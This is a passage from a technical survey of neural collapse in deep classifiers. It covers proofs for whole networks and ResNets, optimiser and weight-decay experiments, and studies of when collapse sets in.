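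Their first theorem assumes linearly independent training inputs and kernels that behave almost linearly, as many do in high dimensions. If the predictor's kernel is much closer to linear than the random map's, the distance from collapse shrinks by a constant factor per layer, down to a small error. The nonlinear map matters because it keeps the examples linearly independent, so that a nearly linear predictor can fit them. But the theorem holds for any labels, whether correct or random. In their second theorem, collapse is the unique optimum of a kernel regression that also optimizes over the kernel matrix. The kernel matrix is almost unrestricted, so the features are nearly free again.

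The link to ordinary networks relies on the observation that, after training, $W_l^\top W_l$ resembles the average gradient outer product at layer $l$, where $W_l$ is the layer's weight matrix. The correlation averaged 0.74 for ResNets on CIFAR10 and for fully connected networks on MNIST, compared with at most about 0.04 for unrelated directions of that size. Beaglehole and colleagues then split each layer into its linear and nonlinear parts. In fully connected, VGG and ResNet networks with small initial weights, the linear part accounted for most of the fall in the NC1 ratio.

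This supports the mechanism for NC1, though with a correlation of 0.74, other factors may also influence the weights. It gives less support for NC2, since the class means moved strongly toward a symmetric arrangement only in the last layer. Beaglehole and colleagues attribute this to low-rank bias, which is strong when the initial weights are small.

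## From 2022: proofs for whole networks

The kernel and gradient-based theories include the inputs, unlike the unconstrained-features model, but each omits some part of ordinary training. An end-to-end theorem starts from the inputs and covers every layer. It can describe either the parameters with the lowest loss or the parameters that gradient descent reaches. These coincide in the unconstrained-features model with weight decay, because at every other critical point the loss decreases in some direction. Whole networks have no such guarantee, so a theorem about one set of parameters doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

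### Assuming the pattern of errors

The earliest attempts analyzed the whole network but made an assumption about its outputs. *Neural Collapse in Deep Homogeneous Classifiers and the role of Weight Decay* (Rangamani and Banburski, 2022) studies ReLU networks without biases, trained on squared loss with weight decay $\lambda$. It assumes symmetric quasi-interpolation, meaning that the network outputs $1-\epsilon$ for the correct class and $\epsilon/(K-1)$ for each of the $K-1$ other classes, with the same $\epsilon$ for every training example.

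Most of collapse then follows from the last layer alone. At a critical point the gradient with respect to $W$ vanishes, so $\lambda W=-\frac1N\sum_{i,c}r_{i,c}h_{i,c}^\top$, where $r_{i,c}$ is the error in the scores. Putting in the assumed errors gives

$$w_c=\frac{\epsilon}{\lambda(K-1)}\,m_c ,$$

which is NC3. The scores now fix the inner products of the class means, and their cosines come out at $-1/(K-1)$.

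The result depends mostly on the assumption, which has two further problems. First, the proof sketch infers NC1 from the equal scores, but features with equal scores can still differ in directions that the classifier ignores. Second, the assumed errors sum to zero over the classes, so the weight vectors sum to zero at a critical point. Without a bias, each example's scores must then also sum to zero, but the assumed scores sum to 1, so no critical point satisfies the assumption. An unpenalised bias in the last layer removes the contradiction, and the assumed scores are then those of the unconstrained-features model under squared loss.

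Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Classifiers trained with the Square Loss*, made the same assumption for stochastic gradient descent on networks with normalised weights. They required the gradient to vanish on every batch, not just on average. For two classes and batches of one example, this gives NC1, because each feature vector must be a multiple of the classifier's weight vector. But the multiples have opposite signs for the two classes, which is impossible for ReLU features because they cannot be negative. Xu and colleagues also argue that stochastic gradient descent with weight decay never settles on one set of weights, so exact NC1 never occurs. Both papers analyse points where training could stop, but neither proves that training reaches them.

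### Near-optimal loss with batch normalisation

*Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (Pan and Cao, 2023) replaced the assumption about errors with one about the loss. Its networks have batch normalisation just before the classifier, which shifts and rescales each feature coordinate so that its average over the batch is zero and its standard deviation is a learned number $\gamma_k$. If the batch is the whole training set, the average squared length of the features is $\lVert\gamma\rVert^2$. Weight decay on $\gamma$ therefore penalises the size of the features, a penalty that the unconstrained-features model had to assume.

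A penalty of $\frac\lambda2(\lVert\gamma\rVert^2+\lVert W\rVert_F^2)$ corresponds exactly to $\lambda_W=\lambda$ and $\lambda_H=\lambda/N$, which gives $\kappa=\lambda\sqrt K$. Pan and Cao require $\lambda<1/\sqrt K$, which is the familiar condition $\kappa<1$. This threshold does not depend on the number of examples, whereas the threshold for a fixed penalty on each feature vector does.

Suppose the penalised cross-entropy is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. Pan and Cao proved that for most classes the average cosine between two examples of the class is at least $1-O\big((K/\lambda)^{O(K)}\sqrt\epsilon\big)$, and that for most pairs of classes the average cosine is at most $-\frac1{K-1}+O\big((K/\lambda)^{O(K)}\epsilon^{1/6}\big)$. The proof uses the Jensen's inequality step in the lower bound for cross-entropy. If Jensen's inequality is nearly an equality for a strongly convex function,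 the points where the function is evaluated must lie close to their average.

The theorem covers any training method, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a stronger guarantee, but it only describes networks very close to the best solution. With ten classes and $\lambda=0.005$, and assuming the unspecified exponent on $Ke/\lambda$ is only 1, the loss must be within about $2\times10^{-11}$ of the minimum to guarantee an average cosine above 0.99 in nine classes out of ten. The theorem does not address whether training gets a network that close. In experiments on synthetic data with networks of four and six layers, Pan and Cao found that collapse strengthened with weight decay when the network had batch normalisation.

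### Two linear layers at the end

In October 2024, *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, by Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, gave the first proof that gradient descent produces neural collapse in a deep network. The proof covers networks without biases, trained on squared loss, that have any number of nonlinear layers followed by at least two linear ones.

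Let $H_l$ be the features that enter layer $l$, so that $H_L=W_{L-1}H_{L-1}$ and the output is $W_LH_L$. Two linear layers are balanced if

$$W_L^\top W_L=W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top .$$

Suppose that they are, and that the output equals the label matrix $Y$ exactly. The columns of $H_L$ are combinations of the columns of $W_{L-1}$. By balance, these span the same space as the rows of $W_L$, so the features have no component that the classifier ignores. Applying the pseudoinverse of $W_L$ to $W_LH_L=Y$ then recovers the features:

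$$H_L=W_L^{+}Y .$$

Examples of the same class have the same column in $Y$, so they have the same features, which is NC1. The extra linear layer removes scatter in the ignored directions, as the penalty on $H$ did in the unconstrained-features model.

Real networks meet both conditions only approximately. Let $\lVert W_LH_L-Y\rVert_F\le\epsilon_1$, let the two sides of the balance equation differ by at most $\epsilon_2$, and let $r$ bound the sizes of the weights and features. For small enough $\epsilon_1$, Jacot and colleagues proved that

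$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)}\le\frac{r^2}{N}\,\frac{\Psi^2}{\Big(\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}}-\frac{2\epsilon_1}{\sqrt N}\Big)^2},\qquad \Psi=r\Big(\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt n-\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{d\,\epsilon_2}\Big).$$

Halving the output error and quartering the imbalance cuts the bound by a factor of about four.

NC2 and NC3 need more. The features $W_L^+Y$ are a rotated and rescaled copy of the labels only if $W_L$ stretches all the directions it uses equally. The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value, measures how far this fails. It is 1 when the stretching is equal. If there are $L_2$ linear layers, all balanced, with product $P$, then repeated use of the balance equation gives

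$$PP^\top=(W_LW_L^\top)^{L_2},\qquad \mathrm{cond}(W_L)=\mathrm{cond}(P)^{1/L_2}.$$

The head's uneven stretching is spread across its linear layers. If $P$ stretches one direction 100 times as much as another, $W_L$ stretches it 10 times as much with two linear layers, 2.5 times with five and 1.6 times with ten. As $L_2$ grows, the class means become orthogonal and line up with the weight vectors, provided that the condition number of $P$ does not also grow.

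### How training meets the conditions

Jacot and colleagues proved that gradient descent with weight decay achieves the low error and the balance, and hence NC1. The proof requires a first layer with at least $N$ units, and no later layer can be wider than the one before it. The activation function must be smooth with a slope that stays above zero, such as a smoothed ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs. The initial weights must be small in the second layer and large in the others.

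Training then has two phases. In the first, the wide layer ensures that the squared gradient is at least a constant times the loss throughout a region around the starting point. The loss therefore falls exponentially, and the error becomes small in a time of order $\log(1/\lambda)$. In the second phase, weight decay removes the imbalance between the linear layers. As in the unconstrained-features model, gradient flow on the loss alone leaves this imbalance unchanged, and weight decay makes it shrink like $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

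The second phase is slow. With $\lambda=0.001$, reducing the imbalance a thousandfold takes about 3,450 time units, or 3.5 million steps of size 0.001. This agrees with the observation that collapse continues long after the network has fitted its data.

The width is the least realistic requirement. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR10, a fully connected first layer would need 50,000 units, or about 154 million weights. Mondelli notes in a talk abstract, *The Provable Emergence of Neural Collapse*, that the proof works in a linearised regime with tools from the neural tangent kernel. Kothapalli and Tirer had found that a fixed tangent kernel produces no more collapse than a random network. This finding is consistent with the theorem, because the collapse in the theorem occurs in the linear head, which weight decay keeps changing after the loss is small.

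For NC2 and NC3, Jacot and colleagues gave two conditions that ensure a well-conditioned head, but they did not prove that gradient descent reaches such a head.

One is that the network is at a global minimum of the penalised loss. If the nonlinear layers alone can fit the labels, every linear layer can pass $K$ directions on unchanged, which adds $K$ per layer to the penalty. The global minimum can't have a higher loss than this network, which limits how uneven $P$ can be, and the limit does not depend on $L_2$. The limit is very loose, though. With ten classes and five nonlinear layers, if each nonlinear layer also adds $K$ to the penalty and the data-dependent factor is 1, the bound on $\mathrm{cond}(P)$ is about $e^{58}$. Guaranteeing a condition number below 1.1 for $W_L$ would then take around 600 linear layers.

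The other condition concerns large learning rates. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is stable only where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is below $2/\eta$, and in practice training often settles near this edge. Jacot and colleagues showed that a badly conditioned linear head makes the Hessian too large for stability. If the step size is of order $1/L_2$, a product of layers starting somewhere in the first half of the head must therefore be well conditioned. The argument assumes that training settles near the edge of stability, which is often observed but has no general proof.

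In their experiments, the conditions appeared with much less depth than the bounds require. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with one to five linear layers at the end, and a ResNet20 on CIFAR10 with one to six. NC2 in the last layer improved clearly as the linear head grew deeper, while NC1 hardly depended on the head's depth. The linear layers became more balanced during training, apart from a plateau that ended when the learning rate dropped. The nonlinear layers stayed less balanced, but as their number grew from four to twelve, all except the last one or two became more balanced and relied less on the ReLU. This suggests that the theorem may apply roughly to networks without a linear head, although ordinary classifiers have a ReLU where the proof requires a linear layer.

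### Collapse without balance

Balance turns out not to be necessary. Wu and Mondelli worked with three layers in the mean-field limit, where the first layer has infinitely many units and each contributes an infinitesimal share of the output. Units can then move far from where they started, so the network learns its features instead of staying close to a fixed kernel. The features are the average

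$$h(x)=\mathbb E\big[a\,\sigma(u^\top x)\big]$$

over all units, where $u$ holds a unit's input weights and $a$ its $d$ output weights. A linear classifier $W$ follows. Training uses squared loss, weight decay and a small amount of random noise of strength $1/\beta$.

At a stationary point, the condition on the output weights $a$ gives an equation for the whole feature matrix. Leaving out a constant that scales the output, it is

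$$H=-\frac{1}{\lambda N}\,W^\top(WH-Y)\,Q ,$$

where $Q$ is the $N\times N$ matrix of average products of the first layer's responses to pairs of examples. The right-hand side begins with $W^\top$, so every feature vector lies in the space that the classifier uses. If the loss is also small, then $WH\approx Y$ and again $H\approx W^+Y$. Wu and Mondelli turned this into a bound: the smaller the loss and the gradient, the closer the features are to NC1.

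The noise makes exact balance impossible. At a stationary point with equal penalties $\lambda=1/\beta$, the average of $aa^\top$ equals $W^\top W+I$, and the identity term stays the same size however weak the noise is. To check whether collapse still occurs without exact balance, they trained a network on MNIST digits relabelled by their remainder after division by 3, with the last layer frozen. A normalised measure of imbalance ended between 0.59 and 0.85 in four runs, yet NC1 fell along with the loss and the gradient. The same happened on three groups of CIFAR100 classes, with features from a pretrained ResNet50 as inputs.

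Their convergence theorem covers gradient flow from a random start, with a smooth activation such as the sigmoid and a large enough output scale. The flow brings the penalised loss down to order $1/\beta$ and eventually makes the gradient small. If $\beta$ is large enough, the NC1 measure then stays below any chosen $\delta$ at almost all later times. The proof needs $\beta$ to grow like $1/\delta^3$, so a tenfold smaller target requires noise and weight decay a thousand times weaker. The condition on $\beta$ also contains a factor $N^6$. The theorem establishes that collapse happens in this setting, but it gives no useful estimate of when, and it does not cover NC2 or NC3.

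Because the network has real inputs, Wu and Mondelli could also bound its test error. If a linear rule separates each class from the others with a margin, a two-stage version of the training gives both NC1 and a test error of order $\log N/\sqrt N$. The first stage keeps the classifier fixed, and the second trains the whole network. The margin condition already makes the problem easy, so the result shows that collapse and low test error can occur together, but not that either causes the other.

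### Shallow ReLU networks on well-separated classes

Both of these training theorems rely on weight decay and squared loss. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, October 2025) proves a form of collapse for cross-entropy without any penalty. The result applies to two-layer ReLU networks, whose width need only be at least $K$. But the data must be orthogonally separable, meaning that two inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't. The weights must also start small, with the input and output weights of each unit equal in length.

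While the weights are still tiny, they mostly rotate. Each surviving unit turns toward the examples of one class. Inputs from other classes then have a negative inner product with its weights, and the ReLU outputs zero for them. Different classes therefore activate different units, which makes their features orthogonal. Later, as the weights grow without limit, the units of a class turn toward the direction $u_c$ that gives the largest margin for the inputs of that class. In the limit, the features of an example are

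$$h(x)\propto\langle u_c,x\rangle\,\bar\phi_c ,$$

where $\bar\phi_c$ is a fixed direction for the class. All examples of a class thus lie on one ray, but they can differ in length.

In a small example, one class has inputs of length 1 at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees in the plane, and the other has them at 180, 210 and 240. The best direction for the first class is 30 degrees, so its three feature vectors have lengths in the ratio 0.87 : 1 : 0.87. The ratio $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$ is 0.21 for the inputs and 0.0096 for the features, and longer training doesn't lower the second value further. The network can't reach exact NC1 here, because Hong and Ling's condition would require a single unit to respond equally to three inputs in two dimensions. If the network rescales its features to length 1, the remaining scatter disappears.

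The other properties hold in adjusted form. The class directions are at right angles, as expected for non-negative features, and form a simplex after centring. When the classes have equal margins, each weight vector points along its centred class direction. Min and colleagues describe where gradient flow ends and attribute the result to the training path alone. Their result requires the condition on the data, which they say simple real data satisfy approximately.

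### A depth-width law for linear networks

None of these theorems predicts how much a given layer contributes. He and Su had measured a roughly constant factor per layer, and *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, October 2026) derives such a factor from the data, depth and width. It treats training as Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior on the weights, and finds the most probable inner products of the features in each layer given the labels.

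The equations become solvable if the inner product of two inputs depends only on whether they are the same example, belong to the same class or belong to different classes. Each layer then has just two relevant eigenvalues, one for differences between classes and one for scatter within them. The theory pairs each eigenvalue with a companion that measures the pull of the labels. From layer to layer, one grows by the same factor by which the other shrinks, so their product never changes. The factors due to learning, $t_B$ between classes and $t_W$ within them, depend only on these products, and so they are the same in every layer:

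$$\mathrm{NC1}^{(l)}=\mathrm{NC1}^{(0)}\Big(\frac{t_W}{t_B}\Big)^l .$$

For $L$ hidden layers of width $d$, when $d$ is large and the label noise small, the total reduction depends on depth and width only through $\tau=L/d$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{NC1}^{(L)}}{\mathrm{NC1}^{(0)}}\approx e^{-s},\qquad s\,e^{s}=\mu\tau e^{K\tau}.$$

The number $\mu$ measures the scale of the labels relative to the network's scale before learning, and it equals $K$ when the two match. With five classes and $\mu=20$, the labels vary four times as much as expected from the untrained network. NC1 then falls further in deeper networks and less in wider ones. With 16 layers of width 256, it falls to 46% of its value at the input. Doubling the depth to 32 layers lowers this to 28%, but doubling the width to 512 as well brings it back to 46%.

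This result concerns the most probable solution under the Bayesian model, which is neither the minimum of an ordinary training loss nor the end of an ordinary training run. Gawade and colleagues compared it with networks trained by a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the same distribution. On four Gaussian classes with 16 layers of width 256, collapse in the trained networks was slower in the first layers and then followed the predicted factor. The main restriction is the symmetry of the inputs, which makes NC2 and NC3 hold before the first layer, so the law does not explain how they arise. For a nonlinear network on a task without this symmetry, an approximate version of the theory predicted the decline of all three measures, but the trained networks collapsed more strongly than predicted in the deeper layers.

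### Very deep ResNets and transformers

The theorems so far cover plain stacks of layers. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, dealt with architectures in common use, and their result concerns the best solution. Each block of their ResNet adds a correction to its input and normalises the sum:

$$H_{l+1}=\mathrm{LN}\big(H_l+\sigma(W_lH_l+b_l)\big).$$

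LayerNorm (LN) shifts each feature vector so that its entries average zero, then rescales it to length $\sqrt d$. The penalty $\lambda$ applies to every weight matrix except the first.

The penalised loss of this network has two parts. The first depends only on the last-layer features $H_L$ and the classifier. With these features treated as free variables, this part is the loss of an unconstrained-features model with vectors of fixed length. The second part, $\frac\lambda2\sum_{l<L}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2$, is the weight penalty on the layers that produce the features. The network's loss can never be lower than the minimum of the unconstrained-features model, and it comes close to that minimum if the penalty needed to produce the features is small. Súkeník and colleagues proved that this penalty vanishes as the number of blocks grows.

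One dimension is enough to see why. Suppose the blocks have to turn the number 1 into $e^a$, and each multiplies its input by $1+x$. Since $(1+a/L)^L\to e^a$, a weight of about $a/L$ will do. The total cost is

$$L\Big(\frac aL\Big)^2=\frac{a^2}{L}.$$

The penalty is smaller when many blocks each do a little than when a few do a lot. For $a=2$, it is 0.4 with 10 blocks and 0.04 with 100. The approximation is rough at 10 blocks, because $1.2^{10}$ is 6.2 instead of 7.4, and hitting the target exactly raises the penalty to 0.49. At 100 blocks, the exact penalty is 0.041.

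Many real networks have two weight matrices in each block, and then the sum of squared weights no longer falls with depth. If both weights equal $x$, a block multiplies its input by $1+x^2$. Reaching a factor of $e^a$ over $L$ blocks requires $x^2\approx a/L$, so the squared weights sum to about $2a$ at any depth. Layers without residual connections are worse still, because each needs nonzero weights just to pass its input on.

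| Blocks or layers | One matrix per block | Two matrices per block | Plain layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 4 | 1,004 |

Deep models have a low-rank bias because every direction that a plain layer carries adds to the penalty. A residual block carries all directions without this penalty. Súkeník and colleagues point out that with residual connections, full collapse in the last several layers becomes optimal again.

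For real data, the proof constructs a network of depth $L$ that moves one training example at a time. A group of blocks moves the example along a smooth curve to its target position, while the biases keep the ReLU at zero for all other examples. This network's loss exceeds that of the collapsed solution by order $1/L$, and an optimal network's loss can be no higher. Near the collapsed solution, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the optimal features are within about $L^{-1/2}$ of a collapsed solution, up to logarithmic factors.

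The construction uses far more blocks than an optimal network would need, so the theorem guarantees little at realistic depths. For 50,000 images in ten classes, with 64 feature dimensions and $\lambda=0.005$, the proof's bound on the extra cost falls to 1 only after more than $10^{13}$ blocks. An optimal network would move many examples together, but no one has proved how many blocks it would need.

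The same reduction works for transformers, the architecture behind language models. Attention layers combine information from earlier tokens, and the proof uses the first one to give each context its own position. The later blocks then move contexts as the ResNet moves images. Collapse follows under cross-entropy or squared loss if the context determines the label, as it does when a model classifies reviews. In ordinary language modelling, the context doesn't determine the next token, and the best transformer instead approaches whatever solution is optimal in the matching model with free features.

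For blocks with two matrices, Súkeník and colleagues recover the result only if the penalty on those blocks shrinks faster than $1/\log L$ while the penalty on the classifier stays fixed. They also describe a dataset on which collapse fails if both penalties stay fixed. This matters for the networks that prompted the question, because ResNet18 blocks have two weight layers and practitioners don't usually reduce weight decay as they add depth. The best features for such blocks with fixed penalties are still unknown.

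To test whether depth helps at ordinary sizes, the team trained networks with 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR10 and the IMDB film reviews. All had 64 feature dimensions and trained on cross-entropy for 5,000 epochs, with five random starts per setting. Weight decay was 0.005 for blocks with one matrix and $0.005/L$ for blocks with two. At the end of training, deeper networks had better measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3. At the larger depths, especially for ResNets, the trend was consistent with a power of $L$, as the theory predicts. Some transformers trained unstably, and the team reported only the runs that had converged. The theorem is about networks with the lowest loss, whereas gradient descent found these ones, so the matching trend is evidence that training gets near the best solution, at least in networks this small.

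## Tests of the theory on trained networks, 2021 to 2026

The theorems about the unconstrained-features model lead to predictions about ordinary training. If the loss decreases in some direction from every critical point except the collapsed simplex, the choice of optimiser should not matter. If a penalty on the features can stand in for weight decay on the lower layers, replacing one with the other should change little. Researchers have tested these and other predictions on trained networks, and the results depend on parts of the training procedure that the model leaves out.

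### Three optimisers that reach collapse

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR10 for 200 epochs, with weight decay of 0.0005 and no data augmentation. They used SGD with momentum, Adam, and L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent steps and searches for a good step length. They tracked NC1, how far the weight vectors and the product of weights and class means were from their predicted forms, and the size of $b+W\mu_G$, which is zero when the bias cancels the global mean. All four measures fell towards zero with every optimiser, although test accuracy differed notably between optimisers.

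The test used one architecture and one recipe per optimiser. The three optimisers it covered all minimise the same penalised loss. AdamW does not, and its way of applying weight decay has become the default in many modern optimisers.

### Where weight decay enters the update

Let $g$ be the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to $W$, and let $P$ stand for whatever the optimiser does to a gradient, such as averaging it over past steps. Coupled weight decay feeds $g+\lambda W$ into $P$. Decoupled weight decay feeds in $g$ alone and then shrinks $W$ directly. Training can therefore come to rest only where

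$$P(g+\lambda W)=0\ \text{ (coupled)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(g)+\lambda W=0\ \text{ (decoupled)}.$$

With coupled decay, training comes to rest where $g+\lambda W=0$, a critical point of the penalised loss. With decoupled decay, the resting point depends on $P$. Momentum $\beta$ multiplies a steady gradient by $1/(1-\beta)$, so SGD with decoupled decay (SGDW) rests where $g+(1-\beta)\lambda W=0$. This is still a critical point of a penalised loss, but at $\beta=0.9$ the penalty is ten times weaker. Adam divides each gradient entry by its recent size, so a steady gradient of any size gives a step of $\pm1$. AdamW therefore rests where $\lambda W=-\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which is generally not a critical point for any penalty.

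Zhao and colleagues studied the effect on the sum of the $K$ weight vectors, $s=W^\top\mathbf 1$, whose size they call NC0. If NC2 and NC3 hold and the weights stay bounded, $s$ must tend to zero, because the centred class means sum to zero. Under cross-entropy, the columns of $g$ each sum to zero, so the loss never changes $s$ and only weight decay can shrink it. With SGDW,

$$s_t=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,s_0,$$

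whatever the layers below the classifier do. Zhao and colleagues measured a fall of 68.9% in NC0 over 200 epochs on FashionMNIST. The formula gives about 69% for a learning rate of 0.0679, weight decay of 0.0005 and their schedule of learning-rate cuts. SGD with coupled decay also drives $s$ to zero, roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ times as fast.

For adaptive optimisers they proved a result in a simpler case, sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. They fixed the features at the simplex $M^\star$ and trained only the weights, starting from zero. The sign of each gradient entry then never changes, and decoupled decay gives

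$$W\to\frac1\lambda\left(2I-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right).$$

Every weight vector now contains the same unwanted component, and every entry of $s$ tends to $-(K-2)/\lambda$. For ten classes, the cosine between the weight matrix and the matrix of class means is 0.6, but NC3 requires 1. $WM^\star$ is still exactly proportional to $M^\star$, because a component shared by all weight vectors does not affect differences between scores. Zhu and colleagues' product measure for NC3 would therefore show perfect collapse, though their separate measure of the weights would not. With coupled decay, $s$ grows at first, but Zhao and colleagues proved that it then tends to zero under a suitable learning-rate schedule.

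These results contradict Zhu and colleagues' wider conclusion that collapse does not depend on the training algorithm, but not their theorem, which covers only the critical points of the penalised loss.

### Nearly 3,900 training runs

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 and VGG9 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 with SGD, Adam and Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient. They ran each optimiser with coupled and with decoupled weight decay. For each combination of network, dataset, optimiser and decay type, they tried three learning rates, six momentum values and six weight decay values, which made 108 runs per combination and 3,888 in all. About 2,500 of these runs reached 99% training accuracy. The table gives NC1, NC2 and NC3, in that order, for one recipe modelled on the 2020 experiments and for each optimiser's run with the lowest NC3.

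| Optimiser | Weight decay | 2020-style recipe | Run with lowest NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.05, 0.29, 0.35 | 0.02, 0.19, 0.13 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.26, 0.46, 0.80 | 0.01, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.04, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.04, 0.23, 0.17 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 0.20, 0.54, 0.78 | 0.01, 0.14, 0.49 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.13, 0.50, 0.58 | not given |
| SignumW | decoupled | 0.30, 1.15, 1.40 | not given |

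With the same recipe, decoupled decay gave weaker collapse for every optimiser. After tuning, SGDW had the lowest NC3, as expected if momentum only weakens its penalty. AdamW's best run matched or beat the others on NC1 and NC2, and failed only on NC3 and NC0. These results support the claim that features can collapse under AdamW while the weights fail to align with them, which is narrower than Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that AdamW does not produce neural collapse.

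To isolate the cause, they kept the total weight decay at 0.0005 and gradually shifted it from the decoupled to the coupled form. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. Training for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 improved AdamW's NC1 and NC2 in some runs but barely changed NC0 and NC3. The same gap appeared in a ResNet50 on ImageNet and in the unconstrained-features model, where AdamW's NC0 and NC3 stayed at least ten times larger than those of the other optimisers.

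Their preliminary runs on a small vision transformer were less clear. NC3 first fell and then rose as weight decay increased, with both Adam and AdamW. They kept every run above 50% training accuracy, so some of these networks may never have reached the terminal phase.

### Training without weight decay

Ji and colleagues argued from gradient flow that cross-entropy leads to collapse without any penalty, though very slowly. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 on FashionMNIST by SGD without weight decay, and every run fitted the training set perfectly within 40 epochs. After 2,000 epochs, the lowest values were about 0.2 for NC1, 0.55 for NC2 and 0.7 for NC3, whereas the best run with weight decay had reached 0.02, 0.2 and 0.13 after 200 epochs. The networks trained without it kept improving slightly between 200 and 2,000 epochs, which fits the logarithmic rate in the theory, but in practice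 collapse of the usual strength needs weight decay.

Momentum strengthened the effect of weight decay. Two SGD runs with weight decay of 0.005 and momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 ended with almost the same training loss but clearly different collapse measures. The theory of the penalised model suggests that this happens because the mismatch between $W^\top W$ and $HH^\top$ shrinks at a rate set by weight decay. A step with momentum of 0.9 acts like a step three times as long as one with momentum of 0.7, so the mismatch has shrunk further by the end of training.

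### A penalty on the features instead of the lower layers

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with penalties on the classifier and the features instead of ordinary weight decay, and found a similar degree of neural collapse and similar test accuracy. The same held on MNIST, where test accuracy was 99.57% with the feature penalty and 99.60% with weight decay. They set $\lambda_W=\lambda_b=0.01$ and $\lambda_H=0.00001$ without extensive tuning.

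This supports substituting one penalty for the other, at least for this network. It does not test whether features behave as free variables, because a network produced them from images in both versions. The random-label experiments address that question more directly.

The comparison also leaves the model's quantitative predictions untested. On CIFAR10 these penalties give $\kappa=10\sqrt{5000\times0.01\times0.00001}\approx0.22$, so under the model the network should assign the correct class a probability of about 0.80. The collapse measures do not depend on scale, so they cannot confirm this probability.

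### When collapse sets in

In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (April 2026), Anamika Paul Rupa studied what determines when collapse appears. Rupa trained fully connected networks with Adam, using cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then squared loss. Cross-entropy alone had not produced collapse in a test run, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$ never fell below 0.076 in 600 epochs. Rupa defined the start of collapse as the first epoch with this ratio below 0.01, or below 0.05 for networks that could not reach 0.01.

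The table gives averages over three runs on MNIST with ReLU units. Epochs include the 200 with cross-entropy.

| Varied | Values | Epoch of collapse | Average feature length then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 383, 327, 310, 257 | 1.24, 1.13, 1.10, 1.08 |
| Weight decay | 0.00001, 0.00005, 0.0001 | 380, 290, 297 | 1.04, 0.98, 1.08 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | never | none |
| Hidden layers | 5, 7 | 297, 340 | 1.08, 1.11 |
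| Hidden layers (0.05 cutoff) | 2, 3 | 273, 250 | 1.43, 1.42 |

The time of collapse varied much more than the feature length at collapse. Rupa therefore proposed that each pairing of network and dataset has a characteristic feature length that marks the onset of collapse. Rupa also multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 after the cross-entropy phase, which changed the average feature length from 16 to 4.9 or 49. In all cases it fell to about 1.1 by the time of collapse, and the collapse times did not differ significantly.

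The feature length at which networks collapse varies more than these sweeps suggest. For ReLU networks it rises from 1.08 to 1.81 if the cutoff for collapse is 0.05 instead of 0.01, because the features are still shrinking as the classes tighten. It also depends on the combination of architecture and dataset. ResNet-20 collapsed at a feature length of 5.87 on MNIST but at 1.68 on FashionMNIST and 1.52 on CIFAR10. On MNIST, the gap between the two architectures persisted when both used Adam.

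Rupa used the unconstrained-features model to derive a feature length of $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}\approx0.95$ for ten classes, close to the 1.05 measured for the fully connected network. But the derivation gives each class a single feature vector and penalises it as strongly as the classifier's weight vector. If each of the 6,000 examples per class in MNIST has its own penalised feature vector, the predicted length falls by a factor of $6000^{1/4}\approx8.8$, to about 0.11. The agreement therefore depends on a choice of penalties that ordinary weight decay doesn't determine. The model does explain why weak weight decay hardly affects the length, since both penalties shrink in proportion.

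Feature length is also a poor predictor of collapse. In all 12 runs that met the strict criterion, it fell below its final threshold before the network met the collapse criterion, by an average of 75 epochs (standard deviation 51). But one can know the threshold only after networks of the same kind have collapsed. Rupa also compared feature length with training loss, training error, weight norm and gradient norm, and found that none gave a useful early warning.

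Width was the most consistent influence on timing. Weight decay had a smaller effect than gradient-flow theory suggests. In that theory, the slowest scatter decays at a rate proportional to $\lambda$, but a tenfold increase in $\lambda$ only cut the squared-loss phase from 180 epochs to 97. Adam may explain part of this difference, because its rescaling makes the step from a small weight-decay term nearly independent of $\lambda$.

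At a weight decay of 0.0005, the ratio stalled at about 0.03. Rupa describes this as too much regularisation for collapse, although these runs would have passed the 0.05 cutoff used for shallow networks. Strong weight decay can also favour low-rank solutions in deep models, but those solutions still satisfy NC1, so they don't explain the stall.

The effect of depth is uncertain for a similar reason. Rupa reports that networks with three hidden layers collapse fastest, but the cutoff was easier for the shallow networks to meet. Going from five to seven layers delayed collapse, whereas Súkeník and colleagues, who trained for much longer, found stronger collapse in deeper ResNets and transformers at the end of training.

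### Formulas for NC1 that disagree

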